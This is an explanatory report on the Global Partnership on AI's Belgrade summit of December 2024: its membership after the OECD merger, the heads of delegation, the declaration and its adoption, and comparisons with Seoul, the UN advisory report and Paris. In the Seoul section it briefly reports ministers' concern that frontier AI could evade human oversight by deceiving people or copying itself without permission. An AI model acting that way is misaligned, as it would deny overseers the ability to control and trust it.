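# The GPAI Belgrade Ministerial Summit of December 2024: attendance, membership and reception

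## GPAI and its membership before Belgrade, 2020 to November 2024

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a group of governments that works on AI policy with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) gave members no legally binding rights or obligations, though members do commit to the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding recommendation that OECD countries adopted in May 2019. Ministers and officials from the group met in Belgrade on 3 and 4 December 2024, five months after GPAI merged with the OECD's own work on AI. The merger raised the number of countries in GPAI from 28 to 44 and caused most of the confusion about who belonged to it at the time of the summit.

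### Founding and enlargement

Canada and France developed the idea for GPAI during their successive G7 presidencies in 2018 and 2019. They first proposed an "International Panel on AI" modelled on the UN's climate panel, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), which dates both presidencies a year too early. The United States stayed out at first but joined as a founder in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The name changed because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The United States also favoured placing the secretariat at the OECD and basing GPAI on the OECD AI Principles.

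Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI on 15 June 2020 with the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It then admitted new members at three annual summits.

| Date | Who joined | Countries | Members, counting the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2020 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, United Kingdom, United States; also the EU | 14 | 15 |
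| 4 December 2020 | Brazil, Netherlands, Poland, Spain | 18 | 19 |
| 11 November 2021 | Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel, Sweden | 24 | 25 |
| 22 November 2022 | Argentina, Senegal, Serbia, Türkiye | 28 | 29 |

The Government of Poland's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* records the first enlargement, and the declaration that GPAI (2022) ministers adopted in Tokyo records the last. Sources for the second, in autumn 2021, disagree on the number of new members. Al-Monitor reported from the Paris summit, in *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021), that Israel and four other countries joined on 11 November. But the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021) counts 18 member countries and the EU at the opening, and the Czech Ministry of Foreign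 Affairs' *Czech Republic joins Global Partnership for Artificial Intelligence* lists 25 members after the enlargement, a difference of six. Ireland, one of the six, dates its entry to November 2021 in a government answer published by the Oireachtas (2022), the Irish parliament. Al-Monitor also reported that GPAI turned down four applicants in Paris, "at least for the moment", without naming them.

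*Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counted 24 countries and the EU at the ministerial meeting in Tokyo a year later. This matches the Czech list. The four new members then brought GPAI to 28 countries.

### Why GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI

In its original form, GPAI was hosted by the OECD but was not part of it. In 2020 the OECD described the hosting arrangement as a link between policy work and technical debate. The Terms of Reference required every GPAI publication to carry a disclaimer stating that GPAI was a separate entity and that its opinions were not those of the OECD. The expert working groups depended on centres in Montreal and Paris, which Canada and France paid for.

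Brookings traces much of the later trouble to this design. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and because their two centres oversaw all the substantive work, other members felt that the founders had control. Funding was also difficult, because governments find it nearly impossible to pay into another government's centre and countries had joined expecting contributions to be minimal, in kind or voluntary. In an FAQ for prospective members, GPAI (2021) still said that the secretariat relied principally on voluntary contributions. Equal shares came only with the 2022 rules. Brookings blames the unstable funding for frequent staff turnover and lost momentum.

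Experts and governments also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many experts thought they had signed up to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that officials would make policy, in places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The 2022 Terms of Reference settled this in the governments' favour by having GPAI concentrate on applying AI and leave "high-level AI norms or policy" to others. By then the OECD had its own network of AI experts, called ONE AI, and in March 2022 it created a Working Party on AI Governance. This left GPAI and the OECD with overlapping sets of experts in the same building, and the OECD's had the steadier budget.

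The Brookings essay favors the OECD throughout, and it predicted, before the merged body had held its first Plenary, that the merger would solve these problems. Its account of the founders' motives therefore deserves some caution. The part about money looks sound, since GPAI's own documents show its funding rules changing as one would expect if the voluntary model had not worked.

A memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023, which forced a decision. Members negotiated over a replacement during 2023 but failed to agree, then backed a six-month extension to 30 June 2024. This account comes from a concept note of 26 June 2024 that the secretariat prepared for members (GPAI, 2024). The note does not explain why the negotiations failed, and the positions of individual countries are not on the public record.

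Ministers meeting in New Delhi on 13 December 2023 showed no public sign of wanting a merger. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) they promised to strengthen its "independent and unique identity". At the same summit, though, they welcomed a proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. Initially made up of 18 members, the group met five times between January and May 2024 and brought two options to the Executive Council, GPAI's working-level meeting of all members, on 7 March:

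- keep the existing governance and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or
- create a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name.

The Executive Council chose the second option the same day and asked the working group to keep GPAI's identity and brand in the new arrangement. The remaining months were spent settling details. In June, wording about the centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo needed clarifying, and one unnamed member asked for firmer language on equal treatment and oversight of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to object in writing, two days before the hosting arrangement expired.

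India, which chaired GPAI that year, then hosted a ministerial meeting on 3 July. The Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024), an Indian government release, reported consensus on the plan. In the New Delhi Declaration, ministers of GPAI (2024) announced "an integrated partnership with the OECD" and recalled their earlier promise about GPAI's independent identity.

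Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024), citing government insiders, described an Indian plan to make GPAI the leading authority on AI regulation, with nearly 44 members by early 2025 and 65 by February. Neither the declaration nor the concept note gives GPAI regulatory powers. Membership reached 44 immediately but was still 44 when the ministers met in Belgrade.

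### How 28 countries became 44

No country applied to join in July 2024. The merger made every OECD member a member of GPAI, and 22 of GPAI's 28 countries were already in the OECD. The other 16 OECD members had stayed outside GPAI until then:

Austria, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia and Switzerland.

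Adding 16 to 28 gives 44. The OECD reaches the same total by adding its own 38 members and the six GPAI countries outside the organisation: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. This total excludes the EU, which is easy to miss because the OECD mentions the EU in the same sentence as the "44 member countries". The EU does take part, under a protocol to the OECD's founding convention. Older totals such as "15 founding members" and "29 members" include it, so 29 and 44 are not directly comparable.

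The OECD (2024) said that the merged body spanned six continents and aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies. However, 13 of the 16 newcomers are European and three are Latin American. EU member states went from 12 of GPAI's 28 countries to 22 of 44 after the merger. Firstpost had described India's proposal as an answer to the dominance of EU nations and the thin presence of the Global South. On the numbers alone, the merger initially increased EU dominance and did little to expand the Global South's presence.

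Many web pages still carry an old membership list. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists 29 members, which was correct between November 2022 and July 2024. OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)* lists only the 25 members of late 2021. Anyone relying on these pages would mistake Greece, Norway and Portugal for guests at Belgrade, but all three sent delegations as members. The current list, in OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, has 46 countries, including Malta and Saudi Arabia, which joined in February 2026. The other 44 were the members at the time of the Belgrade summit.

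### Equal footing and the governing bodies

The six countries outside the OECD had more reason to insist on "equal footing" than on any other phrase. The concept note defines it as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect of the operation", including discussions, decisions, the work programme and the admission of members and observers. Equal footing was also to extend to jobs in the secretariat. The OECD was arranging for nationals of all members to be eligible, which matters to countries like India and Senegal, whose citizens might otherwise be excluded.

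Equal membership of GPAI does not give Brazil or Serbia a vote in the OECD, which runs GPAI's secretariat. The merged body operates under the OECD's rules of procedure, and the budget its members approve forms part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD members adopt.

GPAI has three governing bodies, and the Plenary makes most of the decisions. It brings together all members at least twice a year and, by consensus, approves the work programme and reports, decides on new members and chooses the chairs. Business, trade unions, civil society, the technical community and the expert centres attend as observers.

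The Council consists of the same members, represented at ministerial level. It gives broad direction, endorses the Plenary's decisions and normally adopts a declaration. The Belgrade meeting of 4 December 2024 was a Council meeting. Members expected the Council to meet about once a year, with the host country paying.

A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between Plenaries, perhaps monthly, but cannot take decisions. The plan for the rest of 2024 was for it to combine the governments on GPAI's old Steering Committee with those on the bureau of the OECD working party, making 15 countries and the EU. Of the 15, only India and Serbia were outside the OECD. Representatives of the expert centres and working groups also had seats. A single expert community, formed from GPAI's former Multistakeholder Experts Group and the OECD's ONE AI network, sits below both bodies.

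### How a country joins, and what it pays

A country that wants to join must meet three conditions, as the OECD sets them out:

- It adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI, the text that contains the OECD AI Principles.
- It shows that it plays an active part in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights, at home and abroad.
- It can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute to the work.

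A government seeking to join GPAI first writes to the secretariat. If the preliminary examination goes well, the government may receive an application form and an invitation to follow GPAI meetings while members consider its case. Existing members then decide by consensus. An exchange of letters with the OECD completes the process, which has no fixed timetable.

The old rules were easier on applicants in one respect and possibly two. A country that had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation could instead endorse a copy of its principles annexed to the Terms of Reference. If a member objected to an applicant, ministers could still admit the country by a two-thirds vote, whereas now a single member that maintains its objection can keep a country out.

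Annual membership dues are now EUR 20,000, down from the EUR 54,000 that the concept note gives as members' contribution to the old secretariat. OECD members pay no separate fee because they already fund the OECD's core budget, so at launch the new dues applied to only six countries. They could raise EUR 120,000 a year in total, far less than the five to seven million US dollars a year that Brookings thinks any new international body needs. GPAI now depends financially on the OECD's budget, and the three expert centres still depend on Canada, France and Japan.

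### The first Plenary and the chairs for 2024 and 2025

The merged GPAI held its first Plenary on 12 and 13 November 2024, according to the summary record of the Belgrade Council (GPAI, 2025). The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) attended and placed the meeting in Paris. Its notice, *OECD Global Partnership on AI plenary* (2024), gives the dates as "12 and 13 December", but this must be a slip, as the agency posted the notice on 21 November. The OECD's (2025) summary of an expert meeting on 14 November also places that meeting immediately after the Plenary. Older documents use "plenary" for GPAI's annual gatherings of experts, so "first" here means the first of the new decision-making body.

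India, GPAI's chair under the old system, and Slovakia, chair of the OECD working party, co-chaired the Plenary for the rest of 2024. The concept note assigned the year-end Council to Serbia, as GPAI's incoming chair, and made Serbia a co-chair for 2025 alongside a country the November Plenary would choose. The Belgrade record names Slovakia as that second co-chair, which implies the Plenary had picked it three weeks earlier.

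Official descriptions of Serbia's role do not match. The New Delhi Declaration welcomed its election as "Lead Chair of GPAI for 2024-25", and the Government of Serbia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* lists it as lead chair in 2025. The Belgrade Declaration (GPAI, 2024) called it "2025 GPAI co-Chair", and a speech the OECD published as *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024) thanked it as incoming co-chair. The title "Lead Chair" came from the 2022 rules, under which one country led with two others in support. Serbia was elected under those rules but took up the post after new ones had replaced them. It chaired the Council in Belgrade on 4 December 2024, with its science minister, Jelena Begović, presiding, and shared the chair of GPAI with Slovakia through 2025.

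## Who attended Belgrade and what was decided, December 2024

The Belgrade summit consisted of a two-day public conference at the Palace of Serbia and a meeting of the GPAI Council, held in Belgrade and over Zoom from 11:00 to 13:30 on the second day. The best evidence of which governments took part is the annex of "confirmed Heads of Delegation" in GPAI's summary record of the Council meeting. It lists 36 of the 44 member countries, five of them online. Serbia's science minister gave a higher figure on the day, and so did a Japanese institute involved in GPAI's work, but the annex supports neither figure.

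### Heads of delegation at the Council

The annex lists delegates' names but not their posts. The posts in the table come from the body of the summary record, the OECD's *Event Programme* (2024) and official pages about individual delegates. A dash marks an unconfirmed post. The annex marks who attended online, and the table lists everyone else as attending in person. A dagger (†) marks countries that became members through the merger.

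| Country | Head of delegation | Post | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Osvaldo Marsico | Ambassador | In person |
| Australia | Daniel Emery | Ambassador to Serbia | In person |
| Belgium | Alexander Hoefmans | Deputy director, office of the State Secretary for Digitalization | In person |
| Brazil | José Mauro da Fonseca Costa Couto | – | In person |
| Canada | Alexandra Dostal | – | In person |
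| Colombia† | Luis Fernando Medina | – | In person |
| Czech Republic | Jan Bondy | – | In person |
| Denmark | Pernille Dahler Kardel | – | In person |
| Estonia† | Jaanus Vänt | – | In person |
| France | Clara Chappaz | Secretary of State for AI and digital affairs | In person |
| Germany | Anna Christmann | – | In person |
| Greece† | Konstantinos Kyranakis | Deputy Minister of Digital Governance | In person |
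| Hungary† | Szabolcs Szolnoki | Deputy State Secretary for Technology | In person |
| India | Jitin Prasada | Minister of State for Electronics and Information Technology | In person |
| Ireland | Eamonn Cahill | – | Online |
| Israel | Avivit Bar-Ilan | – | In person |
| Italy | Maria Tripodi | Undersecretary of State for Foreign Affairs | In person |
| Japan | Takuo Imagawa | Vice-minister, Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | In person |
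| Korea | Sanghoon Song | – | Online |
| Lithuania† | Mindaugas Rukštelė | – | In person |
| Luxembourg† | Max Gerten | Deputy permanent representative to the OECD | In person |
| Mexico | Ulises Canchola Gutiérrez | – | In person |
| Netherlands | Martijn Elgersma | – | In person |
| Norway† | Thorstein Wangen | – | In person |
| Poland | Filip Konopczynski | – | In person |
| Portugal† | Ana Margarida Balseiro de Sousa Lopes | Minister of Youth and Modernisation | In person |
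| Senegal | Aissatou Jeanne Ndiaye | – | Online |
| Serbia | Jelena Begović | Minister of Science, Technological Development and Innovation | In person |
| Singapore | Hong Yuen Poon | – | Online |
| Slovakia† | Ivan Ivančin | State Secretary, Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatisation | In person |
| Slovenia | Polonca Blaznik | – | In person |
| Sweden | Charlotte Sammelin | Ambassador to Serbia and Montenegro | In person |
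| Switzerland† | Thomas Schneider | – | In person |
| Türkiye | Zekeriya Çoştu | – | Online |
| United Kingdom | Amit Thapar | – | In person |
| United States | Stephan Lang | – | In person |

Eight members have no entry in the annex: Austria, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, New Zealand and Spain. Six of them had joined through the merger five months earlier. The annex lists 26 of the 28 older members (93%) but only 10 of the 16 newer ones (63%). Counting only members that attended in person narrows the gap to 21 of 28 (75%) against 10 of 16 (63%), because all five online participants represented older members. With groups this small, two or three more delegations from the newer members would have closed this smaller gap. All six members from outside the OECD, the countries with most at stake in "equal footing", have an entry, though Senegal and Singapore took part online.

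The annex lists only confirmed heads of delegation, so it may leave out other people who attended. For example, the OECD's 2024 speaker pages include one for Dominic Otway, Britain's deputy ambassador in Belgrade, but the annex omits him because Amit Thapar headed the British delegation. One of the eight unlisted countries could likewise have had an official attend, in person or remotely, without naming a head of delegation. The annex is therefore good evidence that the 36 on its list attended, but weaker evidence that the other eight did not.

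The EU, the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also had heads of delegation. The advisory bodies that represent business, the internet's technical community and trade unions at the OECD did too, though the last two took part online. Civil society has observer status in GPAI's Plenary but is not listed in the annex.

### Ministers, ambassadors and officials

Members did not have to send a minister to the Council, and many did not. Published sources confirm the posts held by 14 of the 36 heads of delegation, and seven of those 14 were politicians.

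Full ministers led two of the 14 delegations, Serbia's and Portugal's. France, Greece, India, Italy and Slovakia each sent a deputy or junior minister. The summary record lists India's Jitin Prasada as Minister of Electronics and Information Technology, but the OECD's programme lists him as Minister of State, a junior post. Maria Tripodi stood in for Italy's foreign minister, according to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Undersecretary Tripodi attends the Global Partnership summit on Artificial Intelligence*.

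Ambassadors or officials led the other seven delegations. Ambassadors led those of Argentina (Osvaldo N. Marsico), Sweden (Charlotte Sammelin) and Australia (Daniel Emery), according to the OECD's speaker pages for the first two and the Australian Foreign Minister's *Ambassador to Serbia* for Emery. Belgium, Hungary and Luxembourg sent officials (Alexander Hoefmans, Szabolcs Szolnoki and Max Gerten, respectively), according to their speaker pages. Japan's Takuo Imagawa (the annex has "Takuro") held the title of vice-minister but appears to have been a career civil servant. The Internet Governance Forum's *H.E. Dr. Takuo Imagawa* describes three decades in technology policy and a period running the ministry's telecommunications bureau.

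Canada is very likely the eighth. According to the Internet Society's *AI Infrastructure & Governance Policy in Canada* (2025), Alexandra Dostal was a senior assistant deputy minister at the federal industry department by October 2025 and had previously held the same rank at the fisheries department. Both are civil service posts, so she was probably an official in December 2024, whichever department employed her.

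The honorifics in the annex give a rough range for the remaining delegations. Eleven of the 36 people are listed as Mr, Ms or Dr, which would be unusual for a minister in a document of this kind. The other 25 are listed as "H.E." ("Excellency"), which the annex uses for ministers, ambassadors and even Hungary's deputy state secretary. Five of these 25 are among the ambassadors and officials mentioned above, and 13 have no confirmed post. At least seven delegations, and probably no more than 20, were therefore led by a minister or deputy minister.

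Even the top of that range is far below the figure from NICT, the Japanese research institute behind GPAI's expert centre in Tokyo. NICT's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Serbia Summit 2024* (2024) states that government ministers from 44 member countries came. The report is otherwise a useful first-hand source, since the head of the Tokyo centre travelled with the Japanese delegation, but the annex shows that its count of ministers is wrong. At least two members, and the EU, were represented by ambassadors who already lived in Belgrade. The OECD's page for Emanuele Giaufret, the EU's representative, dates his posting there to September 2021.

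### Guests from outside GPAI

The public sessions were open to people from countries that had no seat at the Council, but speaking at them gave guests no part in the Council's decisions. The OECD's programme listed the first vice-minister of Kazakhstan, which was not a member of GPAI. The programme shows only whom the organisers expected, so it is weaker evidence of attendance than the annex.

Several of the best-known speakers were not part of government delegations. The OECD's *Official Opening of the Ministerial Summit* (2024) lists Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, among the speakers for 3 December. Serbia's prime minister, Miloš Vučević, and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, also addressed the opening. Cormann's deputy, Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, headed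 the OECD's delegation at the Council the next day.

### The official attendance figures

According to *Begovic* (2024), a report by the Serbian news agency Tanjug, Begović told reporters after the Council that all 45 countries attending had agreed on the declaration. GPAI's 44 member countries plus the EU also add up to 45, but the annex lists 36 countries, or 37 members with the EU. The most likely explanation is that the minister gave the number of GPAI members as the number attending.

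A second version of the claim is easier to defend. In the Government of Serbia's *Serbia dedicated partner in advancement, application of artificial intelligence*, Begović spoke of "more than 45 international delegations" at the summit as a whole. That could be right if "delegations" includes organisations and non-members, since the annex has 42 entries, including the EU and the five organisations, and guests such as Kazakhstan's vice-minister would add to that total. The Science Fund of the Republic of Serbia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Summit 2024 held in Belgrade* gives a third version, around 1,000 participants from 45 countries. This figure cannot be checked against the annex, because a speaker or company employee may come from a country whose government sent nobody.

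Attendance forecasts rose considerably before the event. On 5 November the Serbian Ministry of Science, Technological Development and Innovation expected more than 500 international experts, and that month the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit 2024* (2024) advertised "500+" attendees. The OECD later raised this to "1200+" on the same page. The new number also looks like a forecast, since the page was still inviting people to register.

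On the opening day, the ministry's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit opened in Belgrade* (2024) gave attendance as "more than 130 delegates and 1,000 experts". A day later, Begović put the total at over 1,000 participants, including delegations, experts, business people and academics. Begović's description is more credible, because the OECD's page advertised only "100+" experts, and that figure stayed the same when the attendance forecast more than doubled. The figure of 130 delegates is plausible, since it works out at about three for each of the 42 entries in the annex.

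None of these sources explains how it counted attendees. Most are consistent with a total of roughly 1,000 people, about twice the OECD's first forecast. The great majority would have come for the public conference, and perhaps an eighth would have been government delegates.

### No change in membership

Nobody announced an accession or a departure in Belgrade. The Council's agenda had five items: welcoming remarks, a report on the November Plenary, a report on the expert community, the declaration and the chair's closing summary. None concerned membership applications, and the summary record mentions no candidate country. Begović referred to 44 members at the start of the meeting, and her ministry gave the same number three weeks later.

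Such news was unlikely to come from the Council in any case, because the Plenary decides on new members. In the discussion of the declaration, several delegations stressed the importance of an "inclusive and diverse membership". The published text (GPAI, 2024) has one clause on membership, which begins "LOOK FORWARD to welcoming new members, including developing and emerging economies, to GPAI". It then mentions closer work with non-members and other organisations, and ends by requiring "a shared commitment to the OECD AI Principles".

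The clause is a little weaker than what ministers agreed in New Delhi in July, when they called on countries to join "regardless of their current membership status in the GPAI or OECD" and promised a particular focus on low- and middle-income countries. The Belgrade text has the same aim but omits the direct appeal. Neither declaration names a country or sets a target.

### What the Belgrade Declaration contains

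The declaration was the Council's only substantive decision. In the rest of the meeting, the heads of the three expert centres reported on their work, and the secretariat gave a preliminary outline of projects for 2025.

It is a short text, just over two pages, and not binding. Much of it restates earlier commitments to human rights, the OECD AI Principles and the merger. It also confirms that the body's official name is GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". The main forward-looking paragraph commits members to further analysis and best practice on a list of subjects:

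- employment and labour
- data governance, protection and privacy
- intellectual property
- identifying and mitigating risks
- environmental impacts
- sustainable agriculture
- biotechnology
- global divides in access to AI, including those that involve gender and disability.

The rest of the text is mostly about outreach. Members invite companies, universities, unions and civil society to work with GPAI, and they support wider publicity for its findings. They also look ahead to the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 and agree to meet again in Bratislava. The text contains no deadlines, reporting obligations or funding.

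Serbian officials described the declaration in stronger terms than its text supports. The Government of Serbia's *Belgrade Declaration receives full support* said the declaration was about regulating AI, and Tanjug (2024) later quoted Begović as saying that it "insists on mechanisms" for regulating AI legally and ethically. The declaration proposes no such mechanism and does not use the word "regulation". The closest it comes is a general remark that international cooperation helps "effective governance". Tanjug also reported on 4 December that the declaration promotes AI as a protector of intellectual property, but the text only lists intellectual property as a subject for analysis.

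### From consensus to formal adoption

Members had negotiated the wording in drafting sessions before the Council met. The chair agreed to one member's late request to remove "we" from the start of each sentence, a purely grammatical change.

A suggestion to cite UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a set of global standards, was less successful. Begović answered that members were "not fully aligned" on including it and proposed keeping to the negotiated outcome, while stressing that GPAI's collaboration with UNESCO mattered. Only five months earlier, GPAI ministers in New Delhi had reaffirmed their "collective commitment" to the UNESCO recommendation, in a sentence that also covered the OECD's recommendation. The summary record does not identify who made the suggestion or who had resisted it in the negotiations. The change could have come from the 16 countries that joined through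 the merger, since they were not members when GPAI drafted the New Delhi text, but an older member could equally have changed its position.

One delegation also submitted a written reservation about gender. The delegation interpreted "gender gaps" as concerning equal treatment under the law and freedom from discrimination. It used the definition of "gender" in Article 7(3) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which refers to the two sexes, male and female, within the context of society. The declaration mentions gender once, in its list of divides. The reservation did not change the text or block consensus, and GPAI recorded it in a footnote without naming the delegation.

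The OECD's *Closing of the GPAI Summit in Belgrade* (2024) shows that the organisers had billed the session of 4 December as "GPAI Ministerial Council and adoption of the declaration". The delegations did not formally adopt the declaration that day. All of them supported the text, but one asked for more time to complete its internal approvals. Begović concluded that the declaration would count as adopted once all delegations had finished their procedures, after which the secretariat would notify members and publish it. The summary record does not name the delegation either, but Begović told reporters that afternoon that it was the EU.

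The EU's delay was procedural, because its member states have to approve even a non-binding text before the EU can endorse it. The declaration was linked to a meeting of the EU Council's telecommunications working party on 10 December, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Ministerial Declaration of the Summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It then went to the committee of member states' ambassadors on 18 December, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Ministerial Declaration of the Summit* (2024). The ambassadors chose a written procedure, in which governments vote by email. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Ministerial Declaration* (2024) opened the vote that day and gave governments until noon on 19 December to reply. All voted in favour, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2024).

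The EU had handled the New Delhi Declaration the same way. An earlier notice from the Council of the European Union records a written procedure that ended on 26 July 2024, 23 days after the ministers met. For Belgrade, the procedure ended 15 days after the meeting. There is no reason to read the request for time as a sign of disagreement.

On 26 December the Government of Serbia announced that the declaration had been officially adopted with the consent of 44 member states and the EU. The exact date of adoption is unclear, though it cannot have been before the EU finished on 19 December. The published text still carries the date of the Council meeting.

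The announcement also covers the eight countries missing from the annex. Four of them, Austria, Finland, Latvia and Spain, had voted for the text as EU member states on 19 December. For Chile, Costa Rica, Iceland and New Zealand, the only evidence of consent is the Serbian ministry's total of 44. Australia, which did attend, confirmed its support separately in its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia supports collaborative AI research through GPAI Belgrade Declaration*.

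## Belgrade compared with Seoul, the UN report and Paris, May 2024 to February 2025

All 44 GPAI members, including the United States and the United Kingdom, consented to the Belgrade Declaration. Ten weeks later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, those two countries declined to sign a statement that addressed many of the same topics. In May 2024, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit had described severe AI risks in far more detail than the Belgrade Declaration does. In September 2024, a UN advisory body counted 118 countries that took no part in GPAI or any of six comparable initiatives.

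### Seoul, 21 and 22 May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the Seoul summit as a follow-up to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. China Daily reported that leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. The leaders and ministers issued separate texts. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains both.

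The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration. All eleven were founding members of GPAI: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and listed GPAI among the bodies they wanted to work with. An annex covered AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the outcome as an agreement to launch an international network of these institutes, but the annex records only a "shared ambition" to develop one.

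Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative backed the second text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Nineteen of the 27 countries were GPAI members by the Belgrade summit. The other eight were Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. As at Belgrade, more governments may have backed the text than took part in person, since the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* counted representatives from only 19 countries.

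The ministerial statement gives more attention to severe risk than any of the other texts compared here. The ministers were concerned that "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, might, for example, help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight, including by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. On risk, the Belgrade Declaration only lists "identifying and mitigating risks" among subjects for further analysis.

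Neither Seoul text is binding. The leaders also took note of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had no counterpart at Belgrade. Sixteen AI developers initially made these voluntary commitments, promising to publish their own thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

China signed neither government text, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, was among the 16 companies. The lists of signatories do not show whether Chinese officials attended the ministers' session.

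### The UN advisory body's count, September 2024

The United Nations emphasized inclusion. Its High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They served in a personal capacity, so their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), does not bind any government.

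The report examines participation in seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the GPAI Ministerial Declaration (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024).

Seven countries took part in all of them, 68 in at least one but not all, and 118 in none. The 118 include 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one is in the Eastern European group, and none is in the Western European and Others group.

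The figure of seven is not very informative, because it follows from the choice of initiatives. One of them is a G7 statement, so only the seven G7 countries could have taken part in all of them. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) nonetheless presents France's participation as a distinction by calling the country "one of the seven countries participating in all landmark international AI initiatives".

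The figure of 118 is more informative, but it also depends on what the report left out. The sample omits UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions, and the report does not count a country as taking part merely because it belongs to the EU or the African Union. Many of the 118 countries had some part in AI diplomacy outside the sampled forums.

GPAI's entry in the sample is its Tokyo declaration, which predates the merger with the OECD's work. The merger could not have reduced the 118, because the 16 countries it added had already adopted the OECD AI Principles, which are also in the sample.

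The Belgrade Council represented 44 members, equivalent to 23% of the UN's 193 member states, and Senegal was the only African country among them. GPAI's entry rules also make it hard to bring in the 118 countries that most concerned the UN body in its report. None of them had adhered to the OECD AI Principles when the body made its count, and any of them would have to do so before GPAI could admit it.

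The advisory body recommended an independent scientific panel that would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks. It did not propose replacing GPAI, and it wanted the panel to work with research led by the OECD and GPAI. It also recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue, open to all UN members, where governments could share information about serious AI incidents. UN members took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that they adopted later that month.

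### GPAI's ministerial meeting in Paris, 9 February 2025

GPAI ministers met again the day before the Paris summit opened, and this time they invited outsiders. *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a memo from the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs and the best source on the meeting, describes it as an "informal" ministerial meeting of the 44 members and says it advanced discussions on enlargement. Seven countries announced an interest in joining: Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda.

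The North Africa Post's *Morocco to join Global Partnership on AI* quotes a press release from the same ministry, which, together with Serbia and Slovakia, had hosted the meeting at its headquarters. According to the release, the seven came forward soon after GPAI's members approved a process for membership applications. The headline overstates this, since Morocco had only expressed interest. Of the seven, only Malta has joined since.

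The figure of 20 invited states comes from Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*, a Romanian report on Romania's delegation. It also lists representatives of the UN, UNESCO, the African Union and two other international bodies, and reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada and the OECD's Mathias Cormann presented the conclusions. Neither French text gives how many states were invited.

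Attendance is harder to establish than for Belgrade, because there is no published list of delegations. Outsourcing Today reports that ministers from all 44 members attended. But Serbia's foreign minister, Marko Đurić, spoke of ministers and officials from 40 countries, according to the Government of Serbia's *Serbia among pioneers in development of new technologies*, and the French press release mentions only "several dozen ministers". The figure of 44 is probably the total membership rather than the number who attended, as with the attendance claims for Belgrade. The OECD left the meeting out of its list of events around the summit.

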